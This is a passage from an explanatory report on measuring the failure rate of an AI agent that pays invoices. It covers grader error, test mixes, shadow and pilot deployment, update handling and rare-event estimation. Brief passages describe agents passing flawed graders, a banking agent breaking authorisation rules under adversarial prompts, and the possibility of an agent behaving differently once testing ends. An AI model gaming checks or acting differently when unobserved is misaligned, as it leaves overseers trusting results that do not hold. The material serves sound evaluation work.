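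Software engineers found the same problem with human programmers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs, partly because the teams had read an ambiguous specification the same way. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs, and many failures again coincided. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it would have cut the average to less than one if the failures had been independent.

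Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors, as are models from the same developer. The handoff experiment found no vendor effect, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. A checker also gives no warning when it makes the same error as the agent, since, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, two models agree both when they are right and when they make the same mistake. The company should therefore test the agent and its checker together and count the payments that are wrong after both have finished.

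### When the grader misses a failure

A run goes into the record as clean when the grader finds nothing wrong with it. If the grader catches a share s of failures, an agent with failure rate p has a recorded failure rate of only s × p, and the zero-failure formula becomes

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − s × p).

If the grader catches 80% of failures, an agent that fails 1% of the time will have failures recorded in only 0.8% of runs. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence then takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.992), or 373 clean runs, instead of the 299 needed with a grader that catches every failure.

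The 80% is an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the grader caught 80 of 100 known faults, the true share could be as low as 72%, and the test would need about 415 clean runs. The 80% is also an average over different kinds of failure. A grader that catches every wrong amount but no wrong payees may catch 80% of a mixed set of faults. If the agent's only fault is paying the wrong payee, that grader will never record a failure, no matter how many runs the test includes.

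False alarms can make a good agent fail. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs, a perfect agent has a 95% chance of failing the 299-run plan. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinarians usually avoid this problem by investigating every positive result until they can confirm or dismiss it. A payment tester can do the same with flagged runs, but this won't find failures the grader missed.

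### Ledger checks, model graders and human graders

A check of the final ledger is repeatable and hard for a persuasive agent to fool, but someone has to specify the correct outcome. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 agent runs that four public benchmarks had already graded. The experts disagreed with 11 of the 112 grades (9.8%) from a retail benchmark that mainly checks the database. Eight were good runs graded as failures, and three were bad runs graded as passes. In one of the three, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the request to a human instead of processing it. The benchmark's specified outcome was an unchanged database, so the run passed. The payables agent could likewise pass by doing nothing on any invoice whose correct outcome is no payment.

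Experts disagreed with 13.5% and 30.5% of the grades on two benchmarks graded by a model, and with 20% on another graded by fixed checks. The benchmarks used different tasks, so these figures don't show which grading method is more accurate. They also aren't rates of missed failures, because they include false alarms.

The check has to read the ledger rather than the transcript. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a medical benchmark in which a tool reported that an action had "executed successfully" but wrote nothing to the records. The grader looked for that message in the transcript, so it could pass an action that never happened.

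How well a model grader works depends on what it is shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted one fault in each of 300 copies of runs that were correct by design. The faults included refunds of the wrong amount and refunds without the required eligibility check.

| Grader | Planted faults caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
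| Model that reads only the request and the reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model caught nearly every planted fault because it flagged almost every run, including all the clean ones. The model that read only the reply had a similar problem with the two-thirds of faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged those faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, so it detected none of these faults. Comparing each faulty run with its clean original reveals these problems, which the catch rate alone does not show.

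The rules and the step-by-step model both caught every refund of the wrong amount, but the rules missed every invented promise to the customer and the model missed most of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two kinds of AI grader tended to be wrong in the same places, so adding a second grader may not help much.

A grader can also detect a problem without changing the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the gate's model had recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate acted only on crashes and a few fixed checks, so it passed all 125.

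Human graders miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective, the other flagged nine, and eight were flagged by both. If they missed defects independently, the overlap implies about 17 defects in total (15 × 9 ÷ 8), so one person caught roughly 89% of them and the other 53%. The true shares are likely lower, because a defect that one person overlooks is probably hard for the other to see too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, two annotators read transcripts of 30 failed coding runs. One found no mistake in 11 of them, and the other found none in seven. Checking a payment against an invoice is easier than finding a bug in a long transcript, but a tester shouldn't assume that people catch everything.

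The best results come from combining fixed rules with a model. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a grader that checks the final records with fixed rules and uses a model only for matters such as the wording of a reply. The model can't overrule a failed check. In 420 runs, the grader failed all 55 that experts rejected, along with 19 that they accepted. Catching 55 out of 55 would put its miss rate below 5.3% at 95% confidence if the failures were independent, but 29 of the 55 came from one weak model, and all the models attempted the same 70 tasks. The grader's developers also ran the evaluation themselves.

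### Correcting for the grader's errors

When a grader has flagged some runs, a tester can estimate the true failure rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

failure rate = (share of runs flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

If the grader flags 2% of runs, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. If it flags no runs, the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative rates for three of four systems on a film dataset, where one of the grader's error rates was estimated from just three labelled examples.

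Zhang and colleagues conclude that a grader's report of no failures can't establish the true failure rate without independent human data. The zero-failure formula avoids this problem by giving an upper bound instead of an estimate, but it still requires a catch rate from another source. The ordering agent's quality gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its catch rate could be zero, in which case no number of clean runs would give a useful bound.

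Uncertainty in the grader's error rates should also widen the final confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for it. The correction becomes unstable when the catch rate is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the gap between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this gap can change with the model being graded. One grader had a gap of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. A catch rate measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

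Fiedler got more stable results from PPI++. This method starts from a sample of the agent's own runs that people have labelled, then uses the model grader's verdicts on the rest to reduce sampling error. PPI++ is little help when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 payments has a 90% chance of containing no failures, so it can't show how many failures the grader would catch.

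The tester can instead plant known faults among the payables agent's runs, such as a changed account number, a duplicate payment or a credit note paid as an invoice, without telling the graders which runs contain them. Mohammadi cautions that planted faults may differ from an agent's own mistakes. Mistakes by earlier versions of the agent are a good source of faults to plant. The tester should report the catch rate separately for each kind of fault.

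## Does a clean test record carry over to live payments?

If the payables agent completes 29,956 clean runs, the 0.01% bound on its failure rate applies to the agent as the company tested it, on the same mix of invoices as in the test. If the agent or the mix changes, the bound may no longer hold.

Nuclear engineers also have to test a system on the kinds of demands it will meet in use. Testers put the reactor shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain that the safety standard IEC 61508 requires such a test to have independent runs, reliable detection of failures, and test cases that follow the same distribution as the demands in use.

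An AI agent's operational profile is the mix of cases it handles in use and how often each occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that two users of the same system can see different failure rates because they give it different work. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, a user who asked equal numbers of both would get about 73% right answers, while a user who asked nine of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87%.

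### Building the profile from company records

The log of incoming invoices is a better basis for the profile than a list of past payments, which leaves out every invoice that staff rejected or put on hold. An agent that paid everything it received could look perfect on that list. The sample should cover a full year, in case December's invoices differ from March's. The agent should also see the supplier records and the ledger as they stood when each invoice arrived. If the ledger already shows the payment that staff made, the agent may correctly refuse to pay again, and the tester won't learn how it would have handled the invoice when it was new.

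The test should use the original documents too. Invoices rebuilt from database fields leave out the crooked scans and odd layouts that suppliers send. Zhao describes research in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Testing an agent on difficult invoices helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't measure how often the agent fails in use. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

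If a company's test results have a different mix of cases from its live payments, it can weight each class's failure rate by that class's share of live cases, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests. Suppose the agent failed 5 of 1,000 foreign-currency invoices and none of 1,000 domestic ones. The overall failure rate in the test is 0.25%, but if 1% of live invoices are in foreign currency, the weighted estimate is 0.005%. The upper bound on the live failure rate is still about 0.3%, because 1,000 domestic runs without a failure can't rule out a domestic failure rate that high.

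### Allowing for a different mix

Bishop and Povyakalo work out how much a clean test is worth when the live mix differs from the test mix. At 95% confidence, their bound is approximately

upper bound = 3 × the largest value of (share of live cases ÷ clean test runs) in any class.

It assumes the worst case, which is that any failures the test missed are all in the class with the fewest test runs relative to its share of live cases.

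Suppose 30,000 clean runs include 300 on foreign-currency invoices, which make up 1% of the total. The bound is 3 × 0.01 ÷ 300, or 0.01%. If the company starts buying more from abroad and the share rises to 5%, the bound rises to 0.05% even though the agent hasn't changed, because the 300 runs didn't rule out a 1% failure rate on foreign-currency invoices. Another 1,200 clean foreign-currency runs would bring the bound back to 0.01%.

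The bound on the failure rate can change most when a rare class of cases becomes more common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, but only six of them come from a class that makes up 0.2% of cases. If that class grows to 10.2%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. By their formula, 300 extra clean tests of the rare class would have kept it at 0.1%.

Dividing invoices by amount as well as type lets the tester concentrate on the payments that could lose the most. Suppose 90% of payments are for at most $5,000 and the other 10% for up to $50,000, and that a failure can't lose more than the top of its range. The same worst-case reasoning gives each group a possible annual loss of

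250,000 × share of payments × largest loss × 3 ÷ clean runs.

The bound is the larger of the two results, not their sum, because an agent bad enough to reach both figures would probably have failed the test. If 30,000 clean runs match the live mix of payments, the bound is $1.25 million, which comes from the larger payments. If the tester instead splits the 30,000 runs into about 14,200 smaller payments and 15,800 larger ones, the bound falls to about $240,000.

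A deliberately harder test can also give a conservative estimate of the live failure rate. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider a test in which a larger share of cases come from difficult classes than in live use. If the system performs the same within each class in both settings, its failure rate can't be higher in live use than in the test. The tester has to know which classes are difficult, since a wrong guess could make the test easier than live use.

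### Cases that the records lack

If a sample of 30,000 past invoices contains none of a certain type, the rule of three puts that type's share at no more than 0.01% of invoices. But if the agent fails on every invoice of that type, those failures alone could bring its failure rate to the tolerable limit.

Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for every known class, however rare. With 50 rare classes and five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to a plan of 4,600. After five clean runs, a class could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, so the company is safe only while those classes stay rare. Zhao recommends deliberately collecting examples of rare cases with serious consequences. Where nobody can justify a single frequency, Zhao suggests a range of plausible ones, and the company can then use the upper end in the formula.

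Staff can write test invoices for situations they expect, such as a first payment in a new currency. The company can exclude all other cases from the agent's permission to pay. Ordinary code that the agent can't override can send any invoice from an untested class to a person.

### Sandbox, shadow, approval and pilot

The company can test the agent in a sandbox, or in shadow mode, where the agent processes live invoices but its payments don't go through. It can also let the agent make real payments, either with a person approving each one or in a small pilot without approval.

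| Setting | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Wrong payees or amounts, duplicate payments, broken limits | Anything the simulated bank doesn't reproduce |
| Shadow mode | Mistakes on new suppliers, unusual documents and current records | Problems with the bank's replies or with the agent's own earlier payments |
| Human approval | Problems after a real payment leaves, such as a rejected transfer | Errors that the reviewer overlooks |
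| Small live pilot | Problems that appear only when nobody checks first | Failures on payments too large or too rare for the pilot |

The limits of sandbox testing are clearest in trading. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that widens or narrows an agent's authority as the evidence supporting that authority changes. Shajari argues that successful paper trading, which uses simulated money, can show that an agent follows its rules and stays within simulated limits. It is weaker evidence about whether a live market has enough buyers and sellers, what happens when only part of an order goes through, or how the agent responds to an irreversible loss. Shajari proposes moving from paper trading to small, closely watched live trades, but the experiments used a simulated broker and did not test that step.

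*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes what one simulator left out. The simulator filled every order at the current market price and charged no funding costs in any of 14,596 trades. It also closed losing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. With real money, forced sales would come earlier and cost more.

A payables agent is less exposed to market prices, but it depends on replies from a bank. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a trading system, points out that a broker may accept an order and its reply still get lost. An agent that treats the missing reply as a failure and tries again will place the order twice. The system marks such an order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before resubmitting it. A sandbox can't reveal this fault if its simulated bank always replies, so engineers should make the bank accept some payments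 without replying.

Shadow mode tests an agent on live cases instead of invented ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses because testers can record the model's outputs without acting on them. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for links to crime. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation check then flagged a conversion rule that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names, a fault that a test set with only English names would not have revealed.

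In shadow mode, the ledger contains only the payments that staff made. If the agent would have paid an invoice on Monday and staff pay it on Thursday, the tester can't easily tell whether the agent would have paid it twice. Staff payments can also be wrong, so someone has to investigate each case where the agent and staff disagree.

A live pilot can reveal the remaining problems, but slowly. At 50 payments a day, the agent would need about 600 working days, or more than two years, to complete 29,956 runs. If it made 1,000 payments in four weeks without a failure, that would put the rate of failures that appear only in live use below 0.3%. This limit is thirty times the tolerable rate, and a longer sandbox test can't lower it. Engineers can make the sandbox more like live use by reproducing whatever live problems they can foresee.

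Low payment limits keep losses down while the agent builds a record of live payments. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of system in stages, so that safe operation at one scale supports an extension to the next. A clean record on $100 payments is still weak evidence about $50,000 payments if the agent or the bank handles large sums differently.

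### What approvals measure

When a person must approve each payment, the approval records show how often that person objected. If the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 0.1% of payments will go out wrong during the review period, rising to 0.5% once review ends. A reviewer who approves by reflex will record no errors, however many the agent makes.

Weber and Taneja (2026) warn in *The Digital Apprentice* that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Their rule for giving an agent more freedom has the same problem. It requires a person's authorisation, a low correction rate, and a rate lower than it was three review periods earlier. The rate will also fall if the reviewer's attention fades. An agent that never needed correcting can't meet the last requirement, because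 its rate can't drop below zero.

Weber and Taneja recommend checking reviewers with planted errors, as a tester can check graders, though they report no catch rates. In a live approval queue, software must cancel any planted payment that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer catches 54 of 60 planted payments, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 81%.

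The company can use the reviewer's catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the same reviewer checked 10,000 of the agent's own payments and rejected 20 that were wrong. With a 90% catch rate, the agent probably made about 22 errors, and the reviewer missed two. With an 81% catch rate, the reviewer missed about five. The company should also count a payment as a failure if the reviewer corrected it before approving it. Planted errors should be infrequent and unpredictable, because a reviewer who finds one every hour may stay more alert than usual.

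### Hostile inputs need their own test

A failure rate is an average over the cases that arise in ordinary business, so it may not hold when an attacker chooses the cases. If the agent mishandles one invoice in ten million, the company should expect about one failure in 40 years of normal work, but an attacker who discovers what that invoice looks like can send one every day. In Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, an attacker can raise the share of any class to 100%, including a class that has no test runs and therefore no useful bound on its failure rate.

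Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reports results for a demonstration banking agent on synthetic cases. On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the agent broke an authorisation rule 8% of the time. A defensive instruction reduced this to 6%, and a fixed rule in code to 0%. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests.

A second test used 120 requests in which no data field separated improper requests from proper ones. Stricter instructions and a separate classifier model each brought violations to 0%. But the agent with stricter instructions mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the agent with the classifier and the original agent. A company that counted only violations would have seen no difference between the two controls.

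Microsoft says these results illustrate a method and don't estimate how often violations occur in real use. The 72 prompts aren't a random sample of what attackers send, and even if they were, zero violations would still leave an upper bound of about 4% on the violation rate. The fixed rule is easier to trust than the classifier because engineers can read exactly which requests it blocks.

The company should report hostile and ordinary cases separately, since combining them can hide a serious weakness. If the payables agent failed 6 of 72 hostile cases and none of 29,928 ordinary ones, its combined failure rate would be 0.02%, even though it failed about 8% of the hostile cases. Passing either set of tests also gives no assurance about an agent that behaves differently once testing ends.

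### After a change to the model, instructions or tools

IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical use. Salako and colleagues think this is arguably too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. That argument is less reassuring for an agent built on a language model. Zhao cites research that found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A company that rents its model should therefore ask the provider to keep the version fixed, and should treat an update as a new agent.

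If the agent's model, instructions, tools or temperature setting change, the company needs new runs. If only the mix of invoices has changed, it can keep the old runs and recalculate the bound with the new shares. If the company has tightened its grading rules, it can grade the recorded runs again.

Test evidence can also stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. In one of Shajari's experiments, a trading agent had permission to place live orders of up to $10,000, based on tests in normal market conditions. When the simulated market became abnormal, the system withdrew live trading and allowed the agent only to propose paper orders of up to $1,000. It restored the permission when conditions returned to normal. The experimenter supplied the change directly, so the result doesn't show how quickly such a system would detect a real one.

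Running the old and new versions on the same fixed cases is an easy way to find what an update has broken. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) does this for trading agents and records which orders they attempt and why controls reject some of them. A company can use this record to tell whether the new version makes better choices or the controls are blocking its bad orders. The company still needs fresh cases for acceptance, as it does after a repair.

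Conservative Bayesian methods can reuse part of the old evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) instead ask the assessor for only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then use the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose the company believes, with probability θ, that the new version's failure rate is no more than a low value ε. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the tolerable rate p, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n clean runs, the probability that the new version is acceptable is at least

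θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the old version made 300,000 live payments without a failure. With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 0.001%. If the company is also 90% confident that the new version is no worse, there is at least an 85% probability (95% + 90% − 100%) that the new version's rate is below 0.001%. The table shows how many new clean runs would then give a 95% probability that the new version's rate is no more than the tolerable 0.01%.

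| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 2,100 |
| 90% | about 13,400 |
| 80% | about 20,500 |
| 60% | about 30,500 |

At 60% confidence, the old record saves nothing, since a new zero-failure test takes 29,956 runs.

Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have made a system worse. If two of the last 20 updates made it worse, the company might choose 90%. Few companies could count these cases reliably, because detecting a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% takes tens of thousands of runs per update. High confidence is easier to defend when the only change is an added check that can block payments but can't create or alter them. The new version might delay some good payments, but it should send a bad one only where the old version would have sent it too.

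Old records can also be unclear about what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possibility and using the lowest. If a log shows two bad payments but not whether each had the wrong payee or the wrong amount, the company would repeat the calculation for zero, one and two wrong payees. It would also need a new calculation for each claim it wants to make because, as Salako and Muhammad explain, the least favourable prior for predicting a clean run of future payments differs from the one for bounding the failure rate.

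## Can very rare failures be measured without millions of runs?

Supporting the payables agent's tolerable failure rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 runs without a failure, and each tenfold cut in that rate requires about ten times as many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the same problem in aviation, where a computer may be allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear.

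Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. To conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, an engineer must essentially have believed it before the test. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

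### What a lower failure rate costs to prove

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The payables agent partly fits, because the company can run many copies at once. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

Suppose each run takes two minutes and costs $0.50 in model fees, and the company does 20 runs at a time. A person paid $60 an hour then spends two minutes checking each run, which adds $2.

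| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Running time | Cost | Time to receive that many invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 hours | $7,500 | 3 working days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2 days | $75,000 | 6 weeks |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 3 weeks | $750,000 | 1.2 years |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 7 months | $7.5 million | 12 years |

Cost and the supply of invoices are bigger problems than running time. If the company doesn't assume an average loss, it needs 749,000 clean runs, which would cost $1.9 million to protect a loss budget of $50,000 a year. An automatic checker with a known catch rate could reduce that cost to little more than the model fees, but the company would still need three years of invoices.

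### Testing failure-prone cases more often

Importance sampling is a way to get more information from each run. The tester draws failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = probability of the case in live use ÷ probability of the case in the test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

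Suppose 1% of invoices are in a foreign currency and the agent fails on 1% of those, but never on domestic invoices. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%. In a plain test of 10,000 runs, about 100 invoices are foreign and the tester expects one failure. There is a 37% chance of seeing none.

If half the test invoices are foreign instead, the tester expects about 50 failures in 5,000 foreign runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01%, which is correct. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between tests, is about 14% of the failure rate. A plain test would need about 500,000 runs to be as precise.

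This precision depends on the tester being right about domestic invoices. Suppose the agent also fails on one domestic invoice in 10,000, which brings its true failure rate to about 0.02%. The 5,000 domestic runs would have a 61% chance of producing no failures, and the tester would then typically report a rate of 0.01% with a small standard error. Those clean runs can only show that domestic failures affect less than 0.06% of payments, which is six times the tolerable rate. So importance sampling can measure a known weakness with relatively few runs, but the tester still needs clean runs elsewhere.

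### Learning where the failures are

A tester who doesn't know which cases are likely to fail can try to find out during the test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the test towards the kinds of case that have failed so far. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

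In one template, a juggler has some golf balls and a fraction of them are blue. The fraction can take 31 values, which are equally likely at first. After each round of testing, the method calculates each value's share of the failures, weighted to reflect the original probabilities. The value's new sampling probability is 90% of its old one plus 10% of that share. If the share for 2/7 stays at 82%, its probability rises from 3% to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten. The method does the same for every other name and number in the template. For the final estimate, it samples from a mix of the learned and original probabilities, so that every version of the template can still appear, and applies the importance weights.

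The 82% is a real result. When the fraction was 2/7, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong. In one example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In two other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen's failures and 81% of Gemini's.

The largest reduction in model calls was for Gemini on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer calls than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With the same settings, the next-largest reduction was a factor of 17, the median was just under three, and in a few cases the method did not reduce the number of calls.

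The savings also depended on voting. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to locate. On the template where voting over 16 answers gave a 156-fold saving, voting over four gave a factor of only 1.06.

"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated was about 0.017%, which is higher than the payables agent's tolerable rate. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures in 100,000 problems with eight-answer voting, and the paper leaves them out of the savings results.

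### Why payments are harder than arithmetic

Nobody has shown that this method works for payment agents. The company would have to describe invoices by features such as currency, document type and tax rate, and estimate from its records how often each combination occurs in live use. If it thinks foreign credit notes are half as common as they are, it will also halve its estimate of the failures they cause. In the arithmetic templates, the experimenters chose these frequencies themselves, and a formula gave the correct answer to every version.

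The method also needs some failures to update its probabilities, so a round without any leaves them unchanged. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% needs about 10,000 runs to produce its first failure, and an agent ten times better needs about 100,000. Testing a very good agent may therefore take almost as many runs as before. The payables agent also makes each payment once, without a vote, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective in that setting.

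A more serious problem is that the method may learn one weakness and miss another. Suppose it learns to draw foreign invoices, and as a safeguard the tester takes about 1,000 of the test's 10,000 runs from the live mix. If the agent also makes duplicate payments on 0.01% of live invoices, and the learned part of the test almost never draws those invoices, the test has a 90% chance of containing no duplicate payment. The confidence interval would then look narrow because it reflects only the failures the test found.

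### Choosing which cases to repeat

A tester may only want to find more failures, not estimate how common they are. Broadwater and Broadwater, who compared five runs per prompt with 150, also tried to predict which prompts that looked safe after five runs would produce an unsafe response. They trained a classifier on the prompts' wording and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The classifier had not seen the 150-run results, which came from a separate test.

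For Qwen 2.5 7B, 41% of the top-ranked tenth of prompts failed at least once in 150 runs, compared with 16% of all prompts. Testing only that tenth would have found a quarter of the hidden failures. For Gemma 3n E4B, testing the top tenth would have found 19%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed is much simpler and did nearly as well.

The payables team could use the simple version by rerunning invoices that resemble past failures. But most of the hidden failures in this experiment ranked outside the top tenth, so a low rank is poor evidence that an invoice is safe. The 41% was measured on prompts chosen because they looked risky, so it can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary use.

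### Forecasting the worst case

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be. They gave each query a probability of producing a particular bad output. These probabilities differ even if the model behaves well on every query in the test, and the highest tends to rise with the number of queries.

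Their method assumes that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest query's failure probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 invoices has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The natural logarithm goes from −6.9 to −4.6, so it shrinks by a third. If it does so twice more, the chance is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 invoices and 13% for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

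The tests mainly used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

A factor of ten is too wide a margin for the payables agent, because the company could lose ten times its loss budget. The forecasts also extended only to a thousand times the size of the test and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind. They could still help a company decide whether to look for invoices with a much higher risk than any it has tested.

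### Making the model more likely to fail

This forecast requires a failure probability for each query, which takes many runs to measure by repetition. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful answer, although the same harm could take many other wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 0.01%.

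The paper also found that rewording a request could greatly change its risk. In one case, a new wording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700. A precise failure rate for one invoice may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a similar invoice from another supplier.

Later methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in their simplest tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They used two small models and events that were easy to verify, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. They also describe the risk of under-coverage,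 where the altered model often produces one form of the failure but rarely produces another that matters in the original model.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied models given extra training to avoid certain errors, such as comparing two secret codes insecurely. Two thousand runs typically found no error either before or after the training, so they couldn't show whether it had helped. Their method reverses the training's effect until the error is common enough to measure, then works back to the error rate of the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it estimated rates down to about 0.001%, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference value.

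These three methods need access to the model's weights or to its probabilities for every possible token, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies, not agents that use tools over many steps.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to continuing partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model to pick out these answers.

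A company could try a simpler version in a sandbox without seeing inside the model. Suppose the payables agent opens the wrong supplier's record in 1% of runs, and then pays that supplier in 1% of those. In 10,000 runs, it opens the wrong record about 100 times. If the tester saves the state of each of those runs at that point and continues it 100 times, about 100 of the 10,000 continuations end in a wrong payment. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01%. This estimate rests on about 100 failures, while 20,000 ordinary runs would have produced about two. Because the continuations share only 100 starting points, these failures provide less information than 100 independent ones would.

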